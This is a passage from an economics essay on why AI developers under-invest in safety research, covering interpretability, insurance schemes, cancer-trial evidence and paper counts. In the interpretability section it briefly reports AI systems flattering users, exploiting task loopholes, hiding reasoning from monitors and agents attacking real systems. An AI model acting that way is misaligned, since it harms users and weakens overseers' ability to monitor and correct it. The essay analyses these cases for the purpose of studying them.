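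A developer can underfund interpretability research even if it captures all the value, because the benefit may be too hard to measure. Suppose an interpretability team costs $5 million a year and its findings save each of a developer's 2,000 engineers 1 per cent of their time. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, the savings are worth $10 million, twice the cost of the team. But no manager could detect a 1 per cent improvement while the models, software and staff were changing, so the team would struggle to defend its budget against a team that could point to a new product. If the findings also helped engineers at other companies, the developer would have a second reason to spend too little, because it would not capture that part of the value.

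If this argument is right, developers should neglect interpretability, which makes its popularity harder to explain. One commenter answered that successful companies often have leaders who will pay for things with no immediate reward, such as a good workplace culture. Another thought that even excellent leaders do this for only one or two of the many things a company needs, and that short-term incentives shape the rest.

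### Has it produced better models?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts collects cases in which interpretability improved AI systems. In one from 2013, two researchers used a new method of tracing a network's decisions to find an image classifier that beat all others on a standard test. More recently, researchers found that language models contain induction heads, which continue a pattern by looking up what followed it earlier in the text. That discovery led to better versions of an alternative kind of language model. Potts also credits research on how models track word order with helping them handle very long texts.

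These cases weaken the claim that interpretability has done nothing for capabilities, but they don't show that it has paid the companies that fund it. Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include engineers' informal analysis, much of which companies would do without a dedicated team. The best-documented discoveries are also public, so any developer can use them. They are fairly good evidence that interpretability research has value and that this value is widely spread.

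The two best-known company teams have moved away from trying to understand whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and others, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it still does some basic science.

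If full reverse-engineering had been paying off commercially, both teams would have had a strong reason to continue it, so their change of course counts somewhat against plex's explanation, at least for the older research programme. The change also fits the worry about diffuse value, since a team that looks for results within 18 months will do less of the slow work that improves everyone's understanding. But both teams said they changed course because of what safety needs, and the failures of feature maps gave them a scientific reason to try something else.

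### Finding faults before and after release

In 2025, Potts knew of no clear case in which interpretability had made a model safer. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively, people noticed the problem in the model's answers, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found the features that caused the flattery or used them to design the fix.

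Amodei reported more encouraging results from an exercise at Anthropic. One team gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei hoped that developers would eventually give every leading model a "brain scan" before release, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

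Developers have since gained a stronger reason to look inside their models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers that read only a model's text will miss more problems. Anthropic also used interpretability to investigate why its agents had attacked real systems in 2026. In such cases it matters whether the agent internally represented its target as real or as part of a test, and its actions alone may not show which.

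Interpretability research protects a developer's revenue if it prevents a scandal or lets a delayed model go on sale sooner. It also protects people who have never bought the model, a benefit the developer doesn't capture. No company has published an estimate of how much revenue an interpretability tool has protected, so the share of the value that developers capture is unknown.

Tools for debugging a model's training are easier to link to a better product. When a developer trains a model on preferences between answers, a few bad pairs can teach it something unwanted. Ai2, a non-profit that releases its models and the means of training them, described a project to debug this kind of training in September 2026. Using Ai2's system, Goodfire predicted how a model's behaviour would change, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes that kept the training's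 wider gains in ability. An engineer who can do this needs fewer expensive training runs to find a mistake.

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026) also claims that the company halved a language model's hallucinations, or invented facts, by using interpretability to guide reinforcement learning. Customers notice invented facts, so a developer could profit from this improvement much as OpenAI profited from RLHF. As with RLHF, the value of the technique itself depends on how well the next best method would have done.

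Both projects support plex's prediction that developers would use interpretability to build better products. They give weaker support to plex's fear that this would make dangerous systems arrive sooner, because removing a fault makes a model easier to sell but not necessarily more capable of anything dangerous. The extra revenue can still pay for a more powerful model.

### What customers pay and what investors expect

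Amodei saw a market for explanations of AI decisions. Lenders must by law be able to explain mortgage decisions, which stops them from using models whose workings they can't inspect, and companies avoid AI in some other settings because a few mistakes could do great harm. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves. So the head of a leading developer thought interpretability could be profitable, but he was also trying to persuade rivals to fund it, which gave him a reason to make the opportunity sound large.

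Goodfire has the clearest commercial business in interpretability. Its platform lets customers examine a model, change its behaviour and monitor it in use. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* listed Anthropic among the investors. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported that the company raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

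These sums measure what investors expect Goodfire to earn one day. They may expect it to sell to every large developer, or to be bought by one. Goodfire names the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners, but its February announcement gives no revenue figures, and it is unclear how much the partners pay, if anything. Although the valuation is good evidence that experienced investors think interpretability can become a business, it is very weak evidence that interpretability is already one.

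Some of Goodfire's partners want to learn about nature from AI models. Goodfire examined a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on epigenetic data, which describe the chemical marks that help switch genes on and off. Goodfire identified a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, for detecting Alzheimer's disease, and called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. If the finding leads to a drug, patents could protect the drug far better than they protect a training method. But developing a drug from a biomarker would take much more work, and the profit might go to whoever runs the clinical trials.

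The strongest sign of demand from a developer came after the security incidents of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while his staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's agents had caused the breaches. That price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. OpenAI did not buy Goodfire. According to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers.

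That makes economic sense for a non-rival good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool is worth 2 to each of four developers when they all have it, and 5 to a developer that has it alone. Goodfire could earn up to 8 by selling to all four, but only 5 from an exclusive buyer. It should accept a takeover only if keeping the tool from rivals is worth more to the buyer than the rivals would together pay for it. The example leaves out the risk that the developers build their own tools, which would make a guaranteed $5 billion more attractive.

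OpenAI then arranged to use Goodfire's skills without owning the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would evaluate its models and safeguards from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what they learn. thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. If so, OpenAI is a customer, but press reports gave no price. OpenAI had also promised independent assessments under a White House accord, so part of the demand may come from political pressure.

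### An insight, a tool or a private system

Who gets the value of an interpretability finding depends on whether the developer publishes it, builds it into software that others can use, or keeps it inside a system for debugging its own models.

| Form | What rivals can do | How the developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Published insight | Read and apply it at once | Reputation, recruits and a head start |
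| Released software tool | Use it and, if the code is open, copy and improve it | Improvements by others, or fees if it controls access |
| Private debugging system | Try to build their own | Faster repairs and a better product |

Anthropic has given away a good deal of its interpretability research by publishing it. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire, a separate company, reproduced Anthropic's method for tracing connections between features, and so could build on Anthropic's research without paying for it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes even preliminary experiments, such as a way to predict which features will change a model's behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind also helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which describes problems that competitors could work on next.

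Published research can still bring its funder some return. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI could read Cammarata's essay for free, but to get the people who knew best how to apply it, OpenAI would have had to hire them or buy their company. OpenAI had once employed Cammarata, which illustrates Arrow's point that knowledge leaves a firm when its staff leave.

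More people can benefit from a software tool than from an essay because they can use the tool without understanding the research behind it. A developer that releases the code gives up most of the direct income, though outsiders may fix bugs and new recruits may already know the tool. Goodfire keeps control of its platform and can charge for access, which makes the platform a club good.

A developer probably captures the largest share of interpretability research's value when it uses the research to build a private debugging system. Much of the system's value depends on the developer's own training data, partly trained versions of its models and records of past faults. Rivals cannot get these complementary assets from a paper. A company with more models and customers also has more faults to learn from. But keeping the system private may reduce its total value, because other developers' models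 stay as hard to inspect as before. A developer can publish the general method but keep the system built with it private, as Anthropic may already be doing.

### Should researchers withhold results that advance capabilities?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. If researchers understand AI systems well enough to make them significantly more capable, he wants them to keep that understanding private. He suggested a network of people from different organisations who would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

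Soares did not think the field was close to such results when he wrote, and he acknowledged that secrecy would slow research. He also thought it much more important to stop the publication of direct capabilities research. His argument depends on the prediction that if interpretability ever becomes good enough to matter for safety, researchers will come across serious improvements in capabilities first. They would need to stop publishing before that happens.

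One critic replied that Soares had underestimated the harm of secrecy by treating interpretability mainly as a search for insights. It also produces tools, which improve because many people use them. PyTorch, the free software many researchers use to build AI models, became good through thousands of small corrections and additions by its users. A standard interpretability package could improve in the same way and make it fairly easy for anyone to inspect their own models. The critic expected such tools to speed up capabilities too, but preferred a world in which AI was six months further ahead after five years and everyone could look inside their models.

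The disagreement depends partly on how interpretability advances. If progress comes from a few large insights, a small trusted network could find them and keep the dangerous parts private. If it comes from years of use and repair, a closed network would end up with worse tools. The disagreement also depends on how dangerous six months of faster progress would be, and on whether people who can see a fault in their model will act on it.

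Under ordinary commercial secrecy, a developer with a debugging system keeps the results from rivals but uses them to improve its own products. Members of the network Soares proposes would give up that use too, and with it most of the private return. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to join, and the network would probably need donors or governments to fund it.

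## How does unequal capture change which research firms fund?

The share of value a developer captures varies by kind of safety research, which affects both which projects it chooses and how much it spends. The developer ranks projects by the value it captures less cost, whereas society would rank them by total value less cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has one free research team and two possible projects, each costing 20. The first would fix a fault that annoys customers. It is worth 60 to the world, and the developer captures half of that, for a gain of 10 after costs. The second would test for a danger that mainly threatens outsiders. It is worth 200 to the world, but the developer captures only 12 per cent, for a gain of 4. The developer picks the first project, which gives the world a net 40, even though the second would also be profitable and would give the world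 a net 180.

A low captured share wouldn't have this effect if it were the same for both projects. If the developer captured 30 per cent of each project's value, it would gain 40 on the second and lose 2 on the first, so it would choose the second, which is better for the world. When projects cost the same, a firm that captures an equally low share of each does too little research but still ranks them by their value to the world.

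A general subsidy would not correct the developer's ranking of the two projects. If a government paid half the cost of all safety research, the developer's gains would rise to 20 and 14, and the team would still work on the customers' complaint. The subsidy would have to favour the second project, so the government would need some idea of which projects let developers capture only a small share of the value.

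### Evidence from cancer drugs

This distortion is hard to observe because nobody records the projects that firms reject. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) found a way to study it in cancer research. They noticed that regulators had approved eight new lung cancer drugs in five years, all for the most advanced form of the disease, but had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer.

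An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file for one before clinical trials begin, so a long trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. Most trials have to show that patients live longer, which takes much more time when the patients are in an early stage of the disease. For example, a private company funded a 3-year trial of a treatment for advanced prostate cancer, while the US government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial of a treatment for early prostate cancer. Both trials were published in 2011.

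Suppose, to simplify, that a drug stays useful until 40 years after a company files its patent. With a 3-year trial, the company has a monopoly for 17 of the drug's 37 useful years, or 46 per cent. With an 18-year trial, it has a monopoly for 2 of 22 useful years, or 9 per cent.

In the model Budish and colleagues use, a company develops a drug when its expected monopoly profit, *Eπ*, is at least *c*, the cost of bringing the drug to market. *E* is the number of years of monopoly the company can expect, and *π* is its profit in each of those years. Society gains from the drug when its expected social value, *Tv*, is at least *c*, where *T* is the expected number of useful years and *v* is the drug's yearly value if it sells at cost. Both *E* and *T* account for the chance of failure and give distant years less weight. The company therefore captures a share *Eπ*/*Tv* of the drug's value, which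 can differ between projects because *E*/*T* or *π*/*v* differs.

Long trials lower *E*/*T*. Budish and colleagues illustrate a low *π*/*v* with a trial of which pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No company would pay for such a trial, because it couldn't charge people for exercising that way. Published evidence about how AI systems go wrong is similarly hard to charge for.

To test the argument about trials, researchers counted the cancer trials in a National Cancer Institute registry from 1973 to 2011 and matched them with survival rates for 201 groups of patients. Each group had one type of cancer, usually at one stage. Patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body had a five-year survival rate of about 10 per cent and were eligible for nearly 12,000 trials. Patients whose cancer had not spread had a rate of about 70 per cent and were eligible for just over 6,000.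 Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials.

Budish and colleagues checked whether early cancers get fewer trials because researchers have fewer good ideas for treating them. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators often accept blood counts as evidence that a drug works, so a trial doesn't have to wait to see who survives. Among these cancers, those with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. Blood cancers are probably not just easier to research, because those with low survival rates, which researchers could study quickly anyway, had about as many trials as other cancers with low survival rates.

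Society also prefers quick results, so firms' preference for short trials is a distortion only if it is stronger than the public one, and it was. When the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 per cent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 per cent fewer privately funded ones. Public bodies paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known funder that lasted more than 20 years. The registry did not name the funder for about half of all trials, which makes the comparison less certain. All six drugs that regulators had approved to prevent some kind of cancer either relied on publicly funded trials or used a quicker measure than their trials would normally have needed.

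Budish and colleagues estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials. At $100,000 per year of life, that loss is worth $89 billion (95 per cent confidence interval: $7 billion to $172 billion). Quicker trials would save lives even if companies wanted exactly what society wants, so this figure does not measure the distortion. Budish and colleagues also could not separate the effect of patents from the effect of companies being too impatient for profit. The study is good evidence that firms neglect valuable research when they capture less of its value, but it doesn't establish how much harm this causes.

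### How far the comparison with AI goes

Lost patent time can't explain what AI developers neglect, because they probably get little protection from patents and can release a model within months of training it. Trial length measures the share of a drug's value that a firm captures, but nobody has made a similar measurement for different AI safety projects. The size of the effect in cancer research therefore can't be used to estimate its size in AI.

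Firms in both industries may be impatient. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it within a year has little reason to start research that would take five years to become useful, even if it could keep the results secret.

Surrogate endpoints, the quicker measures of success used in cancer trials, may also have a counterpart in AI. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, found that high blood pressure and cholesterol greatly raise the risk of heart disease. Regulators later let companies test heart drugs by whether they lowered these measures, and almost all the important heart drugs reached the market that way. If a company had paid for the study, its competitors would have benefited as much as it did.

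For AI, the equivalent would be a quick test that reliably predicts a rare or distant failure. A developer could then show within weeks that a safety method works, and might persuade customers to pay for a benefit they would otherwise not notice for years. But developers would capture little of the value of the research needed to establish that the test predicts real failures, so governments or donors would probably have to fund that research.

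A bad surrogate can also misdirect research. Levels of a protein called PSA rise with prostate cancer, but a drug that lowers them doesn't necessarily help patients live longer. Similarly, a developer could train a model to do well on a safety test without making it any safer.

### When a provider sells to other companies

A developer can miss out on some of the value of its safety research even when no one outside the market benefits. Many developers sell access to a model to other companies, which build products on it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of competing travel agencies that use the same language model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency would pay for a safer model, but the developer may not receive enough of what agencies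 would be willing to pay to do all the worthwhile safety training.

Tsoy models this as a game with four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each client negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each client decides how much more safety training to do for its own product.
4. The clients compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

Tsoy works backwards from the last step, because everyone takes into account what will happen later. The results depend on these quantities:

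| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *m* | The number of client companies |
| *n* | The provider's safety training, measured in training examples; a model with no extra safety training counts as 1 |
| *k* | The number of examples that a client adds |
| *ρ* | How well the provider's examples transfer to the clients' tasks, from 0 to 1 |
| *λ*<sub>p</sub> | What one example costs the provider |
| *λ* | What one example costs a client |
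| *φ* | The provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, which is the share of the gain from each deal that it gets |

The provider's *n* examples are worth *n<sup>ρ</sup>* of the client's own, because the client can collect examples that fit its business better. If *ρ* is 0.5, then 25 of the provider's examples are worth 5 of the client's. If the client adds *k* examples, its safety level is *k* + *n<sup>ρ</sup>*. Each extra example prevents fewer accidents than the last, so the client has a target level beyond which another example would cost more than it saved. The client adds enough examples to reach the target, or none if the provider's examples already reach it.

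As long as the clients are adding examples, the provider's training saves them work. It saves each client *λn<sup>ρ</sup>* and all of them together *mλn<sup>ρ</sup>*. The provider and its clients would gain most as a group if the provider kept training until one more example cost as much as it saved them. That happens when *λ*<sub>p</sub> = *mρλn*<sup>*ρ*−1</sup>, which gives

*n* = (*mρλ*/*λ*<sub>p</sub>)<sup>1/(1−*ρ*)</sup>.

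But the provider pays the whole cost and gets back only the fraction *φ* of the saving. If clients pay a fixed subscription, it therefore stops at

*n* = (*mφρλ*/*λ*<sub>p</sub>)<sup>1/(1−*ρ*)</sup>.

Suppose there are ten clients, *φ* and *ρ* are both 0.5, and an example costs the provider and the clients the same. Because the provider captures only half the saving, it chooses an *n* of 6.25, a quarter of the 25 that would be best for the group. The formulas apply at both values of *n* only if the clients' target is above 5, since 25 of the provider's examples would be enough to reach a target of 5 or less.

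Now let the target be 8 and each example cost 1.

| | Provider chooses alone | Provider and clients coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's training (*n*) | 6.25 | 25 |
| What it is worth to each client (*n<sup>ρ</sup>*) | 2.5 | 5 |
| Examples each client adds (*k*) | 5.5 | 3 |
| Safety level of each product | 8 | 8 |
| Total cost of added training | 60.25 | 54 |

The products are equally safe in both cases, because the clients do the work that the provider doesn't. The provider's low captured share wastes 6.25 in this example, since ten companies separately do work that the provider could have done once for all of them. The provider has no reason to change this on its own, because raising *n* from 6.25 to 25 would cost it 18.75 and save the clients 25, of which it would get back only 12.5. The clients would do better if they jointly paid for the extra training, but each negotiates separately,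 after the provider has done its training.

A provider can recover less of what its training is worth if clients pay for each token they use. The fee raises the cost of every sale and puts a client at a disadvantage to its rivals, so the client loses more from the fee than the provider gains. If the clients' products are halfway between completely distinct and interchangeable, Tsoy's formula gives an *n* of about 4.1 instead of 6.25.

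With enough clients, the provider may do so much training that the clients add none of their own. The provider's choice then sets the safety level of every product, which can be lower or higher than the level that maximizes the industry's combined profit. The provider gets only part of the gain, which tends to make the level too low. But each client also pays for the business it hopes to take from less safe rivals, and the provider sells those rivals the same advantage, which pushes the level up. If ten clients pay by subscription and their products are halfway between distinct and interchangeable, the formulas imply that the provider underinvests when *φ* is below 0.25 and overinvests when it is above.

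Competition also makes clients set their targets above the level that would maximise their combined profit. The comparison between 6.25 and 25 holds those targets fixed. If the clients also coordinated their training, they would lower their targets, and their products would be less safe.

An industry may spend more on safety than is best for its profits without spending too much. The main version of Tsoy's model counts only the accident costs that fall on companies, not other harm to consumers. When Tsoy adds that harm, the best level of safety training usually rises. It can also fall, because safer models lower the companies' costs, so the companies sell more, and accidents that no amount of training would prevent become more common.

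Making the provider legally responsible would not necessarily help. If a government only moved existing liability from the clients to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost and everyone would invest as before.

Tsoy's results are theoretical and assume that the clients are identical. They exclude catastrophic risks and cover only ordinary faults that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language or bad advice. Paying customers are most likely to care about these faults, yet in the model a provider can still underinvest in fixing them. The model does not cover accidents that mainly hurt outsiders and do not harm clients. No client would offer a higher fee to prevent such an accident, however much bargaining power the provider had.

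### Sharing the cost of exploratory research

The cost of safety training rises with the amount a developer does, so a developer can do a little, but some research is useful only once it is nearly complete. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this makes exploratory safety research especially easy to neglect. Developers have improved RLHF in small steps, but many experts think that much more capable systems will need new designs, such as ones with mathematical guarantees of safety. The cost of looking for such a design is mostly fixed and upfront, and rivals can learn from the result.

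Competition makes fixed costs harder to recover. In another invented example, a safety technique costs 30 to develop and prevents accidents that would cost a developer 1 for each unit it sells. A single company selling all 100 units would gain 70. If four companies sold 25 units each, a company that developed the technique alone would spend 30 to save 25, although the four together would still gain 70 if they all used it. Each would also have reason to wait for another to develop the technique and then copy it. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay 7.5 and have a net gain of 17.5.

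Trout suggests an insurer could bring about this kind of sharing. A company that insures all four developers pays for all their accidents, so it benefits from a technique that any of them can use. It also doesn't mind which of them wins customers. American car insurers already fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash, though Trout describes such cooperation as the exception.

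Trout prefers that AI be insured by a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. If the law required leading developers to insure against catastrophes and they formed a mutual to do so, they would in effect be paying into a joint safety research programme. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes an industry mutual, because it could stop developers from relying on each other to pay for safety research while staying independent enough to act as a check on each member.

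Both proposals take the American nuclear industry as a model. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 damaged the reputation of every nuclear operator, including those that had been careful. The industry then set up a body that inspects plants, conducts research and collects good practices. Plant owners must join this body to buy insurance from the industry's mutual, which uses the inspections to set premiums. Sceptics can point out that Three Mile Island's operator already had liability insurance before the accident. Trout concedes this, but thinks it shows that mutuals handle such problems better than insurers owned by outside shareholders.

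*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against the worst losses and charge them a fee, which they can lower by funding safety research. The government then adds public money using a formula called quadratic finance. The formula takes the square root of each developer's contribution to a project, adds the roots and squares the sum to get the project's total budget. If four developers give 1 each, the budget is 16, so the government adds 12. If one developer gives 4 and the others nothing, the budget is 4 and the government adds nothing. The public money therefore goes to research that several developers want, where each has the most reason to let the others pay.

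These schemes deal separately with the two ways a developer loses value. Liability makes developers pay for harm to outsiders, and a mutual or matching fund makes rivals share the expense of reducing that harm. The fund can't work well without liability, because an insurer has no financial reason to study harm it will never have to pay for. If a catastrophe could cost far more than its policies cover, the insurer will count only the covered losses.

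An insurer would also distort the choice of research. Trout expects one to support work on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, tests for dangerous capabilities and perhaps interpretability, but not speculative new designs that have no bearing on the products it insures. This excludes some of the exploratory research that the argument began with. Insurance can also make developers less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents, so the insurer has to monitor them well enough to outweigh this effect. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI but did not fund the research, concludes that a suitable insurer is unlikely to appear unless a law requires developers to buy the cover. Such a law would create demand for safety research, much as audit laws create demand for testing.

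Trout also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research prioritised more. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. This fits the idea that developers neglect catastrophic risks most, but the survey measured experts' opinions about priorities, not company spending.

### Would cheaper research help?

If AI systems could do much of the work of safety research, developers might be able to afford projects that bring them little benefit. Some of this work is already automated, such as the simulated conversations in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models.

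When a project's cost falls, the share of its value that a firm must capture to make it worth funding falls in proportion. If the project costs a fifth as much, the firm needs to capture only a fifth as large a share. In the following invented example, each project is worth 100 to the world.

| Project | Value the developer captures | Developer's gain if the cost is 20 | Developer's gain if the cost is 4 |
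|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a fault that customers notice | 40 | 20 | 36 |
| Building a test that rivals can also use | 10 | −10 | 6 |
| Studying a danger that no product has yet shown | 2 | −18 | −2 |
| Publishing evidence that hurts its own sales | −5 | −25 | −9 |

Cheaper research makes the shared test worth building, but the cost would have to fall further to make the study of a future danger worth funding. The developer would lose money on the last project even if the research were free.

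The order of the projects also stays the same, so a developer with only enough computing power or expert attention for one of them will still fix the fault that customers notice. Automation would lower the cost of capabilities research too, which may well be a more profitable use of the same computers. Developers could then do more safety research than before while spending a smaller share of their budgets on it.

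In Tsoy's model, the effect depends on whose costs fall. If training examples become half as expensive for the provider alone, *n* rises from 6.25 to 25, the level that was best for the group at the old price. The products don't become safer, because the clients still have a target of 8 and respond by adding fewer examples. If the clients' costs halve as well, *n* stays at 6.25 but their target rises. In the case where doubling the training halves the avoidable accident costs, the target rises to about 11.3 and every product becomes safer.

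AI will lower some research costs more than others. An AI system can run thousands of tests cheaply, but people may still have to decide what is worth testing and whether to trust the results. AISI's Zero Energy network probably cost far more to design than to run, so an AI system that could design such a network would save much more than one that only made the runs cheaper.

As research gets cheaper, the share of its value that the developer captures may also fall. If a rival can use AI to reproduce a published method in a day, or to work out a secret one from a product's behaviour, the developer has less time to profit from being first. A project that costs a fifth as much but brings its developer a fifth as much is no better an investment than before. This matters less for research that mainly benefits outsiders, because the developer could never have captured much of that value anyway.

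Universities, governments and donors don't need to capture any of the value of research, so for them lower costs lead directly to more research. A donor with 20 to spend could fund one of the projects in the table at the old cost and all four at the new one. They would gain less if the companies that build the best research systems kept them to themselves or charged outsiders a high price to use them.

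## Do companies research the safety questions that pay them most?

If developers chose safety research only for its financial return, they would publish many papers on problems that customers pay them to fix and few on dangers that mainly threaten third parties. Nobody outside a company can see what it spends on each project, so two groups of researchers counted papers instead.

### What three developers published

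Delaney and colleagues looked for papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on how to build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. They read the companies' websites and searched an online archive for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and put each in the best-fitting of 11 categories.

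They also asked what each kind of research could do for a company, under three headings:

- **Reputation:** it may attract customers and staff or prevent a scandal.
- **Regulation:** it may help the company comply with rules, though it may also give governments a reason to write new ones.
- **Usefulness:** it may make the company's models better at what customers want.

All three are ways to capture value, but usefulness is the most direct.

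| Kind of research | Papers | Main incentives, according to Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Makes models much more helpful and less likely to offend |
| Interpretability | 19 | Impresses recruits and may help engineers improve models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Lets customers use models where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Satisfies regulators and supports claims of safety |
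| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Brings little public credit, and fixes may limit what agents can do |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes models reliable enough for new markets |
| Safety by design, meaning new kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | Unlikely to improve current products |
| Unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Helps with privacy law and prevents embarrassing leaks |
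| Model organisms | 1 | May alarm the public and invite regulation |
| Multi-agent safety, or risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Helps agents cooperate, but nobody knows whom to blame for failures |
| Control, or limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | Might let a company use a model it can't trust |

These figures come from a corrected version of the study, which Delaney and colleagues released in September 2024 because faulty code had left out some relevant papers. The corrected text still gives Anthropic's share as 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although the category has 19. The 17 is probably left over from the earlier version, so Anthropic's exact share is uncertain but was probably around two-thirds.

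### How well do the counts fit the incentives?

The distribution of papers broadly matches what the theory predicts. Companies had a commercial or regulatory reason to work on each of the four largest categories, which contain 69 of the 80 papers. Only three papers are on safety by design or model organisms, which offered companies little benefit or might even have hurt them.

But this is a fairly weak test. Delaney and colleagues knew the counts when they described the incentives, and someone who knows that a topic is popular can usually think of a reason why. In a stronger test, people would rate the incentives before seeing any counts.

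Human feedback, with 39 per cent of the papers, best fits the idea that companies research the safety questions that pay them most. But the category includes debate and amplification, which have earned much less than the RLHF that made chatbots popular. In some papers, an AI system replaces human raters and judges answers against written principles, which has a clear commercial use because it saves the developer money. Without separate counts for these methods, it is hard to say how many of the category's 31 papers describe research that was likely to pay soon.

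Research on honesty is a poor fit for the theory that companies study the safety questions that pay them most. Delaney and colleagues thought that more honest models would be extremely valuable to companies, yet found only three papers on the subject. They suggested that companies might keep such research to themselves because it is so useful. That may be right, but then either a high or a low number of papers could support the theory. Paper counts alone can't settle the question if nobody knows how much research companies withhold.

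The prospect of a better product also does little to explain why companies research interpretability, because the commercial benefits are indirect. Recruitment helps explain its popularity. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind recruit from the same pool as Anthropic, and together they seem to have published only about half as much on interpretability as Anthropic has. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggested that Anthropic's history and values might explain its number of interpretability papers better than incentives all companies share.

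The researchers left values out of their main analysis. All three companies began partly as attempts to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but it was unclear how that aim would affect the choice between, say, interpretability and robustness. The researchers also thought companies might become more profit-driven as the sums involved grew. Founders' values may well explain why a company does research that doesn't pay, but research done for that reason counts against the claim that companies study what pays them most.

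### Research on systems in use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) conducted a broader study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model that read titles and abstracts, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. They usually divided credit for a paper among its authors' institutions.

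Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 per cent of the universities', so on this measure companies did not neglect safety compared with universities. But the companies concentrated on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. Universities did nearly all the influential work on ethics and bias, which fits the theory because bias often harms people who aren't customers.

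Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses of AI and to problems that have appeared in products. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI contained any of these words, compared with 6 per cent of the universities'.

| Subject of the search | Company papers | University papers | University papers for each company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
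| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 1.2 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation and spam | 8 | 53 | 6.6 |
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 | 2.3 |

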